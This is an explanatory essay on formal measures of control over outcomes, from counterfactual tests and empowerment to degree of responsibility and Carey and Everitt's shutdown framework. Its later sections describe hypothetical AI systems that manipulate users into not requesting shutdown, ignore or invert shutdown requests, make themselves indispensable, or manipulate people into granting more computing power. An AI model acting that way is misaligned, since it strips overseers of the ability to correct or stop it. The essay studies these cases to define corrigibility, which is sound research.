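# Defining control over outcomes by counterfactual dependence and degree of responsibility

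## What control over an outcome means in a causal model

An agent has control over an outcome when it can determine, by its own choices, whether that outcome occurs. This definition is easy to apply when one person turns a tap, but harder when two agents produce an outcome together, as when an AI system proposes an action and a person approves or stops it. Researchers in causal modelling, the logic of multi-agent systems and information theory have developed formal definitions that bear on how much control each agent has in such cases, and these definitions sometimes give different answers.

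People usually answer the worry that the machine holds all the control by saying that "a human is in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the phrase causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. They call a required approval a gate and a veto window a switch. Both definitions concern the person's place in the process, so someone whose approval is required is in the loop even if they click "approve" every time without reading. Baum and Laux deny that this makes the person an overseer.

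Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to justify handing these approvals to an automated check. Still, every tester could have refused the dangerous command and most did not, so we learn very little about which commands will run from knowing that a person can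 refuse them.

### The release example

Suppose an AI system maintains a piece of software and may propose an update. Write P = 1 if it proposes one and P = 0 if it does not. A human may veto (V = 1) or refrain (V = 0), and can also enter a veto in advance, say by freezing releases over a holiday. The update goes out (R = 1) if the AI has proposed it and the human has not vetoed it:

R = P and not V, or in arithmetic, R = P × (1 − V).

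This is a small structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces such models with a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, so there is no flame without both gas and a spark. P and V also need equations, the simplest being P = U₁ and V = U₂. U₁ and U₂ stand for whatever influences the AI and the human (training, instructions, workload, mood), which the model leaves unexplained. Such unexplained variables are exogenous, and the rest are endogenous. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, and it determines the values of all the others. With U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0, the AI proposes the update, the human lets it pass, and it goes out.

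An intervention sets a variable from outside. To compute do(V = 1) in this context, we replace the equation V = U₂ with V = 1, leave the other equations alone and recompute. P is still 1, and R is now 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the counterfactual "had the human vetoed, the update would not have gone out" is true. An intervention affects only variables that depend on the one it sets. If a server fault blocks the release, which amounts to do(R = 0), P stays at 1 and V at 0, so the counterfactual "had the update not gone out, the human would have vetoed it" is false.

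Intervening on a variable also differs from observing it. Suppose a human vetoes only actual proposals, so that V = P × U₂. A veto in the log is then evidence that the AI proposed something, but a veto imposed by intervention provides no information about the AI.

The release equation does not distinguish a required sign-off from a veto. If approval is defined as A = 1 − V, the equation becomes R = P × A, which looks like a required sign-off. The two rules differ only if the human can also do nothing, which blocks the update under a sign-off rule but allows it under a veto rule. This difference matters a great deal when the human is tired or absent. It also explains why Baum and Laux disagree with the structural model on one point. They hold that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the particular output, because the process would have run anyway. In the model, V = 0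 is a value like any other, and the release depends on it. The disagreement is partly verbal, since they grant that the watcher would have stopped a defective output.

### Three questions about one choice

When people talk about control in everyday life, they conflate at least three questions: whether the agent's choice made the difference, whether a different choice would make a difference, and whether the agent could ensure the outcome whatever the others do.

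The first concerns a case where everyone has already acted. Its classical form is the counterfactual test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". In the release example, we can run this test on all four cases.

| AI proposes (P) | Human vetoes (V) | Released (R) | R had the human chosen otherwise | R had the AI chosen otherwise |
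|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the update goes out, both parties' choices make a difference, but when the human vetoes an update the AI proposed, only the human's choice does. In the last row, the update is not sent, and neither party's choice makes a difference to that outcome, because the AI proposed nothing and the human would have blocked the update anyway. Cases like this are one reason few philosophers now accept the simple test as a full account of causation.

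We ask the second question before anyone knows what the other party will do, so the answer depends on a probability. If the AI proposes an update on 90% of days, a veto lowers the chance of a release from 0.9 to 0. If the AI proposes one on only 10% of days, the same veto lowers the chance from 0.1 to 0.

The answer to the third question does not depend on the AI's habits. The human can prevent a release by vetoing it but cannot guarantee one, because the AI might propose nothing. The AI can likewise prevent a release by proposing nothing, but it cannot guarantee one alone. Only the two together can guarantee a release.

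On the day in the last row, the human's veto did not make the difference. The AI proposes on 90% of days in general, so it would have been reasonable that morning to expect the veto to make the difference, with a swing of 0.9. The human could also have guaranteed the result, and did so by vetoing. On a day when the update goes out, the human's choice made the difference to the release, but the human could not have guaranteed it.

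The same split appears in a less artificial case. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car operated jointly by a human driver and a driving assistant, with a separate detector that signals obstacles to the assistant. The driver is distracted and keeps going towards an obstacle, but the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. Without the signal the car would have crashed, so the signal made the difference. But the detector could not have guaranteed safety alone, since the assistant could have ignored the signal and driven on. The driver could have prevented a collision by braking, whatever the machines did, but did nothing that helped to avoid one.

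Using a definition of actual causation adopted from Halpern and Pearl, Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent that outcome, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. The equivalence depends on that condition. If the other agents may do anything, the question becomes what an agent can enforce, which belongs to the logic of strategic ability rather than to causation.

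When an outcome depends partly on chance, an agent can have more or less power to secure it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. When the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time, and the second fails 60% of the time. So by braking, the first car can limit the risk of a crash to 20% whatever the other car does, while the second can only limit it to 60%. Mu and Najib assign responsibility retrospectively, for the strategies the agents actually followed, and treat the choice of a strategy separately, as forward-looking reasoning.

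These measures don't determine who deserves blame. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern grade causal responsibility by how many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on a given choice. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they say moral judgement seems to need both. Legal judgement may depend on something else, such as what a doctor whose drug killed a patient should have known about its side effects.

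### Measuring influence in bits

A different tradition asks how much an agent could do to the world, and borrows its unit from the theory of communication. The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once we know Y. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin fall and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten whichever way it landed. After hearing the report we are in the position of someone guessing the 90% coin, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The report has removed the other 0.53, and this reduction is the mutual information:

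I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information cannot measure control as it stands, because it is symmetric. The coin and the report each carry 0.53 bits of information about the other, but changing the report would not turn the coin over.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a quantity that can. Treat the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and what the agent later senses as the output. Let the agent choose its actions freely, with any probabilities it likes, and ask for the largest mutual information it could achieve:

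empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later sensor state. The free choice makes the measure causal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, spell this out in terms of interventions: one sets the action from outside and sees what follows. Otherwise a human who vetoes whenever an alarm sounds might appear to control releases that the alarm itself was stopping.

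For the human in the release example, let R be what the human later sees. If P = 1, then R = 1 − V. V fixes R, so H(R|V) = 0 and the mutual information is H(R). This is largest when the human vetoes half the time, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. If P = 0, R is 0 whatever the human does, so there is no uncertainty about it to remove and empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The human can reach two such states when P = 1 and one when P = 0.

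Empowerment also depends on what the human knows. If the AI proposes on 90% of days and the human can see whether a proposal is waiting, average empowerment is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 bits. If the human must decide without knowing whether there is a proposal, the channel is noisy, because not vetoing leads to a release only nine times in ten, and empowerment falls to about 0.76 bits. A human who never learned whether updates went out would have no empowerment over them, since Klyubin and colleagues count only influence that the agent can perceive.

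Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does. A human who vetoes 3% of live proposals, about the refusal rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, passes roughly 0.19 bits of information into the outcome per proposal, and one who never vetoes passes none. Both have an empowerment of 1 bit, so empowerment can conflict with measures based on what actually happened.

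### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose a definition of control based on goals, which definitions based on bits or counterfactuals leave out. They complain that people who write about losing control to AI seldom define control. Under their definition, being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

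The formal notions capture the second half of this fairly well, since achieving a goal reliably is close to securing an outcome whatever the others do, with some allowance for failure. They also capture the condition about foregone conclusions, which Chin and colleagues illustrate by observing that nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it arrives. When P = 0, the update is not released whatever the human does, so the human secures non-release only in a trivial sense and has zero empowerment. The formal notions don't capture setting the goal, because V only takes the value 0 or 1 and the model has no variable for whether the human had formed a view about the update, or could have formed a different one.

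Under their definition, people can also lose control without an AI gaining any, so control is not a fixed quantity divided between two parties. If an AI breaks down and can no longer propose anything, the human can no longer bring about a release, and the AI gains no control.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises a related objection to empowerment, that it has no clear interpretation as the capability to attain goals. The paper's own measure adds up how likely a person is to attain each goal they might have, given how people actually behave, and expresses the total on a logarithmic scale. With P = 1 and a human who vetoes exactly when he or she wants the update kept in, both possible goals are attainable and the measure gives 1 bit, the same as empowerment. If the human instead approves everything regardless, only one of the two goals is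 ever attained, and the measure gives zero while empowerment is still 1 bit.

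## Outcome sensitivity: what changes when the human chooses differently

Lawyers know the counterfactual test as the but-for test: the update would not have gone out but for the human's decision to let it pass. The test gives a yes or a no about a single day. To get a number we compare the outcome's probability under two interventions:

total causal effect = P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x*)).

Here y is the outcome, x is the choice whose influence we measure, and x* is the alternative we compare it with. The result is the outcome's sensitivity to the choice.

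In the release example, suppose that the AI proposes an update on 90% of days and the human vetoes on 3% of days, each without regard to the other. The human's effect is still 0.9. The AI's effect is 0.97, because proposing an update raises the probability of release from 0 to 0.97. The two effects add up to 1.87, so they can't be shares of a whole. Each effect depends on the other party's habits, not the agent's own. The AI's effect falls if the human vetoes more often, but the human's effect is 0.9 whether they have never vetoed anything or veto every second update.

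A correlation in the logs is not enough to show that the human controls the outcome. Suppose the human vetoes whenever an alarm sounds, but the veto button is disconnected and the alarm itself blocks the release. The logs may show a perfect match between vetoes and blocked releases, even though the total causal effect of the veto is 0.

### Conditioning on what happened

The total causal effect is an average over all possible days. To assess a particular day, we can use what we have learned about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) describes a counterfactual query as conditioning on an observation and then intervening. In the release model, we use the record of the day to narrow down the exogenous variables, set the human's choice to the alternative, and then recompute the release.

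If the update went out, the AI must have proposed it, and a veto would have stopped it, so the effect on that day is 1. If the human didn't veto and nothing went out, the AI can't have proposed anything, and the effect is 0. The morning's figure of 0.9 was the average effect across these two kinds of day.

On days with a veto, the chance that the update would otherwise have gone out depends on how the human decides. If the human vetoes without looking, the veto provides no information about the AI, and the chance is 90%. If the human vetoes only live proposals, there must have been one, and the chance is 100%. The record is the same in both cases (a veto, no release), and only the equation for V differs.

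Hammond and colleagues note that the counterfactual version requires knowing the underlying deterministic relationships between the variables, while the total causal effect requires only the probabilities that result from interventions. Suppose the AI always proposes, and a faulty server releases the update half the time whatever the human does. In one version, a fair coin toss alone determines whether the server releases the update. In another, the coin toss determines whether the server follows the human's choice or does the opposite. In both versions the chance of a release is 0.5 under do(V = 0) and 0.5 under do(V = 1), so the total causal effect is 0, and nobody could tell the versions apart by setting V and counting releases. Yet in the second version the human's choice makes the difference every day, because the opposite choice would have produced the opposite result.

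The average effect can therefore be zero even when the outcome depends completely on the human's choice in every case, because the effect runs one way in half the cases and the opposite way in the other half. The average seems the better guide to control here, since the human in the second version can't predict which way the button will work and so gets no more use out of it than the human in the first.

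### Choosing the baseline

When the human has more than two options, the measured effect of a choice can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose the AI has proposed a flawed update and the human has three options. Releasing it to everyone causes an outage with probability 0.3, releasing it to a few users first causes one with probability 0.1, and vetoing it prevents the outage. The human releases it to everyone. This choice raises the probability of an outage by 0.3 compared with a veto and by 0.2 compared with releasing the update to a few users first.

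Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, face the same problem when they define degrees of blame and praise. For blame, they compare the action with every alternative and take the largest result. Doing the same for praise would give absurd answers. If Bob does nothing and Tom goes on living, Bob has raised Tom's chance of survival from 0 to 1 compared with shooting him, but nobody would praise him for that. So they compare a praiseworthy action only with a default, which is usually doing nothing but may be whatever people expect in the situation.

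The choice of baseline helps explain why Baum and Laux disagree with the structural model about whether a person who watches and doesn't intervene makes a causal difference. If the baseline is doing nothing, then under a veto rule a human who lets an update pass has an effect of 0, as Baum and Laux maintain, because we are comparing the choice with itself. Under a sign-off rule, doing nothing blocks the update, so approving a live proposal has an effect of 1. If the baseline is instead blocking the update, allowing it has an effect of 1 under both rules. A figure for the human's influence therefore means little until we know the baseline, and a company can often choose a baseline that makes the human's part look large or small.

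The largest difference in outcome between any two available options is probably the best measure of control, as opposed to credit, because it doesn't depend on what anyone considers normal. But it gives full weight to options that are only formally available, such as a veto that would get the person fired.

### Does a costly veto mean less control?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include costs explicitly. They start from what the agent believed before acting, in the form of a probability distribution Pr over causal models and contexts. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

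δ = max(0, Pr(φ if the agent does a) − Pr(φ if the agent does a′)).

This is the total causal effect as the agent sees it, cut off at zero, because an action that made a bad outcome less likely earns no blame for it. They then reduce δ according to how much more the alternative would have cost:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

If the alternative would have had a lower cost, the extra cost counts as zero. Whoever applies the formula chooses N to suit the situation, but it must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The overall degree of blame is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

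Suppose a human lets a harmful update pass. They believed the update had an 80% chance of going out if they did nothing and no chance if they vetoed it, so δ = 0.8. A veto would have taken two more hours of paperwork than doing nothing. Counting each hour as one unit, with N = 10, the degree of blame is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64. If the paperwork had taken nine hours, the degree of blame would be 0.08. With two hours of paperwork and N = 100, it would be 0.784, close to δ.

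In this formula, the paperwork reduces the blame but not δ, which is 0.8 however long the form is. It seems right that the paperwork doesn't reduce control either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner motivate the discount with a case in which Bob could have saved Tom's life by giving up his own. Bob's choice makes a difference of 1, the largest possible, to whether Tom dies, but we don't usually blame Bob for doing nothing. Tom's survival was entirely up to Bob, who had a good reason not to save him.

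However, describing the outcome in more detail can change the answer. The human with the paperwork can bring about "no release" but not "no release and a free afternoon", so a burdensome veto does mean less control over the combination. In extreme cases, it is also unclear whether a burdensome option is an option at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that whether someone with a gun to their head intended their act depends on how we model the set of possible actions. The person had a choice only if we include refusal. Sensitivity depends on the same decision. A veto that would ruin the human counts in full as long as it is in the model, and if we remove it, we have no alternative to compare with. The measure therefore doesn't reflect a veto gradually becoming harder to use.

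Because δ reflects beliefs, it can also differ from the actual effect. Suppose Jones casts the deciding vote for Smith, but the army would install Smith anyway. If Jones is certain of this, the degree of blame is 0, and it rises as the army's chance of success falls. When the agent's own beliefs are the wrong ones to use, as with a drunk driver who feels perfectly safe, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to substitute the beliefs the agent should have had. To measure control, we also need the true probabilities, because a human who wrongly thinks the veto button doesn't work has a δ of 0 even if pressing it would lower the chance of a release by 0.9. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe a hundred fishermen who are plainly to blame as a group, although each has a δ close to 0 because each correctly expects the others to overfish.

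### A shutdown button as a test of control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, apply causal models to whether a person can stop an AI system. They aim to formalize corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues described in 2015 as a disposition to accept human correction without trying to undermine it. In their model, the AI acts first, and the human then either requests a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The AI acts again and ends up either shut down (S = 0) or running (S = 1). It counts as shut down only if any other agents it has created have stopped too. The result has utility U for the human, where 0 is neutral.

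They call the AI obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

so that it certainly shuts down when we set the human's request to "shut down". A weaker condition would be that the AI never actually keeps running after a request, and an AI that talks every user out of asking would satisfy it trivially. The stronger condition also covers requests that the AI has made sure nobody will make.

Obedience is of little use if the human asks for the wrong thing. A human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would on average do worse under the AI's actual policy than with a shutdown. A vigilant human may also request unnecessary shutdowns. How a person could know enough to be vigilant is a separate problem.

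An AI could satisfy both conditions and still avoid being switched off by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition called caution, which requires that the human's expected utility under a shutdown is at least 0. As in the earlier veto example, the human can change the outcome only at a loss, but here the AI may have caused that loss. Carey and Everitt count the burden against the AI, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount is the same whether a veto takes two hours because of company policy or because the AI has filled the form with objections.

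An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Such an AI never leaves the human below the neutral level on average. When a shutdown would be better for the human, a vigilant human requests one and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, letting the AI carry on is at least as good as a shutdown. So the human does at least as well on average as with a shutdown, and the AI's caution ensures that a shutdown is no worse than neutral.

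Carey and Everitt's conditions don't require the outcome to depend on the human. Consider an AI that shuts down immediately whatever the human says. It is obedient, because it is off after every request. The human is vigilant, because the AI's policy is never worse than a shutdown. If shutdowns are harmless, the AI is also cautious, and so it is shutdown instructable. But the total causal effect of the human's request is 0. The human can be sure that this AI is off but can't make it run, just as a human with a veto can prevent a release but can't guarantee one. The conditions cover only one side of control, safety from an AI that won't stop.

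### If the human changed their mind

To tell whether the human is in control or the AI just happens to be doing what they want, Carey and Everitt suggest imagining that the human changes their mind and asking whether the AI would still obey. They take the idea from Alexander Turner, who in 2020 called it non-obstruction and proposed it as the reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

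To make this precise, Carey and Everitt replace two equations in the model, the human's utility function (what they want) and the rule by which they make requests. For example, someone who stops liking a chatbot gets less utility from talking to it and starts asking it to shut down. The AI's policy stays the same. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each change, the human does at least as well on average with the policy as with a shutdown.

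An AI that always shuts down passes this test under any change, because its policy is equivalent to a shutdown. An AI that sometimes keeps running can't pass it for every possible change. If the human stops paying attention just as their wishes change, they may not request a shutdown they need, and even a perfectly obedient AI would then leave them worse off. So Carey and Everitt consider only vigilance-preserving changes, where the human remains vigilant in every situation in which they were vigilant before. Their Theorem 14 states that an AI passes the test for every such change if and only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant.

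The argument for the first half mostly reuses the earlier proof. Suppose the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. After the change, the human is still vigilant by assumption. The AI is still obedient because setting H = 0 by intervention overrides whatever rule the human now follows, and a change in the human's utility can't affect the shutdown, which comes earlier in the causal order. So the AI still stops whenever stopping would be better, and the human does at least as well as with a shutdown.

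For the second half, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the conditions and construct a change of mind that reveals the failure. Suppose first that the human sometimes fails to request a shutdown they need. We keep their behaviour the same but change their utility so that they suffer a large loss whenever a needed shutdown doesn't happen. They remain vigilant in exactly the same situations. If the loss is large enough, they would have been better off with a shutdown, so the policy is obstructive.

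Suppose instead that the AI is disobedient in some situation. We change the human's behaviour so that they request a shutdown there, and change their utility so that they suffer a large loss whenever the AI ignores a request. The human remains vigilant, because anyone who requests a shutdown counts as vigilant. If the loss is large enough, the policy is again worse than a shutdown.

The theorem partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. It leaves out caution, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive. It also sets an extremely strict standard, because the loss in these constructions can be as large as we like. If an AI ignores one request in a thousand, a person who always asks and would lose 10,000 units each time it ignored them loses 10 units on average compared with a shutdown. The AI is therefore obstructive, as is one that ignores every request. Carey and Everitt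 defend this strictness by arguing that any weaker requirement would leave some possible world in which the human suffers from being unable to control the AI. That is a good reason if we want a guarantee. But if we want to compare degrees of control, the total causal effect can distinguish these two AIs and the theorem can't.

### The chatbot that manipulates and inverts

Carey and Everitt illustrate these definitions with a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Half of its users enjoy the conversation (L = 1) and half would rather stop (L = 0). The bot can manipulate the user (M = 1) or leave them alone (M = 0). A user left alone asks for a shutdown exactly when they would rather stop, so H = L, and manipulation reverses the request, so H = 1 − L. The bot then decides whether to shut down or keep talking. The user's utility is

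U = S × (2L − 1),

which is 1 if the bot keeps talking to someone who enjoys it, −1 if it keeps talking to someone who doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down.

Suppose a bot manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It gets users who enjoy the conversation to ask for a shutdown, then keeps talking. It gets users who would rather stop to ask it to continue, then shuts down. The manipulation and disobedience cancel out, so all users get what they want, and the expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A bot that obeys users without manipulating them produces the same result for every user.

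The difference appears when we intervene on the request. If we set H = 0, the obedient bot shuts down and the inverting bot keeps talking. Setting H = 1 reverses both outcomes. In the table below, the effect of a request is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) − P(S = 0 | do(H = 1)), which is how much asking for a shutdown raises the probability of a shutdown.

| What the bot does | Effect of a request | Is the human vigilant? | Expected utility |
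|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone, then obeys | +1 | Yes | ½ |
| Manipulates, then obeys | +1 | No | −½ |
| Leaves the user alone, then inverts | −1 | Yes | −½ |
| Manipulates, then inverts | −1 | Yes | ½ |
| Always shuts down | 0 | Yes | 0 |

In the first four rows, the outcome is as sensitive to the request as possible. This sensitivity doesn't give users complete control over all four bots, because the inverting bot carries on when someone asks it to stop. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, presumably uses "controllability" to mean that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on the agent's actions, so the inverting bot would count as controllable.

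The direction of sensitivity therefore matters too. For the user to have control, a request for a shutdown has to make a shutdown more likely, but with the inverting bot it makes one less likely. The sign of the total causal effect shows this, while its size alone does not. Someone who knew about the inversion could get the outcome they wanted by asking for the opposite, so the user lacks control partly because they don't know about it.

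A positive sign isn't enough either, as the second row shows. The bot that manipulates and then obeys does what users ask, but it has made them ask for the wrong thing, so people who would rather stop stay in the conversation and people who enjoy it lose it. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference, a known proposal for shutdown, can fail in this way. It gives an AI a compensating reward so that the AI has nothing to gain or lose from a shutdown request. In one of their examples, an AI designed this way obeys every request but manipulates the human into never making some necessary ones. The human's expected utility is −¼, whereas a shutdown would have given 0.

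The bot that manipulates and inverts fails only on obedience. Users count as vigilant because this bot never leaves them worse off than a shutdown would, so they never need to ask for one. Carey and Everitt call such a policy "shutdown aligned", because it shuts down whenever that is better for the human, whatever the human requests. It is still obstructive, because it can harm users if their preferences change. Suppose they come to resent being ignored, so that their utility is −2 whenever they ask for a shutdown and the bot keeps talking, with everything else as before. The inverting bot ignores the request of everyone who enjoys the conversation, so the expected utility falls to ½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. The bot that obeys and doesn't manipulate users never ignores a request, so its expected utility is still ½.

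The inverting bot is a problem even without the resentful user we invented. It serves its original, happy users only because it can work out exactly what they want, knowing how its manipulation has distorted their requests. If a user asks it to stop for a reason outside the model, such as a kitchen fire, it will keep talking. Carey and Everitt prove a result along these lines. Suppose an AI is cautious, can determine whether it shuts down, doesn't shut down in every case, and remains suitably uncertain about what the human wants. Then it can be shutdown aligned only if it obeys the human's actual requests and ensures that the human is vigilant.

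In another of their examples, an AI has to choose between three actions to match a person's preference, and it can manipulate the person first. Two models describe how manipulation would change what the person says. An AI that simply maximises the person's expected utility manipulates them, then corrects for the distortion predicted by the model it considers more likely. The expected utility is slightly above ⅔ if that model is right and −⅔ if it is wrong. An AI that leaves the person alone and does what they ask gets ⅔ under both models. In this example, the person's loss of control brings a small gain if the AI's model is right and a large loss if it is wrong.

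### What the conditions take for granted

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a serious problem with using their definitions to build anything. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Their proposed algorithm for maximising any given objective subject to obedience, vigilance and caution is sound, but the designer would need to know that utility function to run it directly. A designer who knew it could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button, because corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in the objectives designers give an AI.

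They suggest that existing methods might come close without complete knowledge of anyone's values. To help with vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, and interpretability tools could detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

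Obedience is the easiest of the three to test because it doesn't refer to anyone's values, so one can change the request and see what happens. But it requires a definition of shutdown. Unplugging a simple system is enough, but unplugging an AI could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents.

The conditions also permit some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as people are better off on balance than they would be after a shutdown, a vigilant human has no need to request one, and the AI can be shutdown instructable throughout. Carey and Everitt's guarantee covers human control only over whether the AI keeps running, not over everything it does while it runs. Carey's thesis, a year later, repeats the definitions and the theorem with the same limitations and includes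 no experiments on actual AI systems.

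## Degree of causal responsibility

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched sides, Mr B would still have won, so no vote passes the but-for test and the victory seems to have no cause. Chockler and Halpern compare this with a 6–5 result, where each of the six winning votes passes the test.

The but-for test also fails when one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle, so by this test her throw wasn't a cause. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. A better test therefore has to count all eleven voters as causes, and also count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's.

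### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl look for dependence under a contingency, which means setting some other variables to suitable values first. If five of the other ten voters had chosen Mr G, the remaining vote would have decided the election. The difficulty is deciding which contingencies to allow. If we could imagine that Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would depend on Billy's throw, which would then count as a cause too.

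Take an event X = x and an outcome φ, in a given model and context. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find another value x′ for X and values w for W, such that (a) φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w), and (b) φ is true under do(X = x, W = w), and stays true if we return any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.
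- **AC3.** X is minimal. If X stands for several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the other conditions.

Z contains the route by which X affects the outcome, and W contains the other variables. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) rules out contingencies that create a new route that played no part in what happened. AC3 prevents us from calling "Suzy threw and sneezed" a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) uses a stricter AC2(b), in which φ must also stay true if we set only some of the variables in W to their new values.

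To apply this to the bottle, let ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters. The equations are:

SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0.

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To test Suzy's throw, we put BT in W and set it to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle stays whole, so AC2(a) holds. If she throws, it shatters, and it still shatters if we return SH to 1 or BH to 0, so AC2(b) also holds and Suzy's throw is a cause.

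To test Billy's throw, we put ST in W and set it to 0. If neither child throws, the bottle stays whole, as AC2(a) requires. If Billy throws, his stone hits the bottle and shatters it. His stone didn't actually hit the bottle, though, so we may return BH to 0, and then the bottle stays whole and AC2(b) fails. Moving BH into W doesn't help, because Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH and makes no difference once BH is fixed.

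In a simpler model with only ST, BT and BS, the two children's throws play the same role, so both count as causes. That would be right if the stones had hit at the same moment. Halpern concludes that we can name one of two rivals as the cause only if the model includes a variable whose value depends on which one it was, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body.

### From cause to degree

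All eleven voters are now causes of the 11–0 victory, just as the six are of the 6–5 victory. To distinguish the two cases, Chockler and Halpern define

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that we have to change from their actual values to satisfy AC2. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In the 6–5 election we don't have to change anything to make a winning vote pivotal, so its degree is 1. In the 11–0 election we have to change five other votes, so the degree is 1/6. With a result of 1001–0 it would be 1/501.

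In the release example, the degrees for the outcome in each row are as follows.

| AI proposes (P) | Human vetoes (V) | Released (R) | AI's degree | Human's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first three rows agree with the but-for test. In the last row, neither choice passes that test. The veto becomes pivotal if we change P to 1, and the AI's restraint becomes pivotal if we change V to 0. Each choice needs one change to become pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

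### Suzy's number

Chockler and Halpern's introduction gives Suzy a degree of 1/2, since her throw becomes pivotal once we remove Billy's. But the model with five variables offers a cheaper contingency. We can put BT and BH in W and hold both at their actual values, so that Billy throws and his stone doesn't hit. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole. We have changed nothing in W, so k = 0 and her degree is 1, as Chockler and Halpern themselves work out later in the paper. (Their closing discussion gives "0 or 1/2", but a cause can't have a degree of 0, so the 0 is presumably a slip.)

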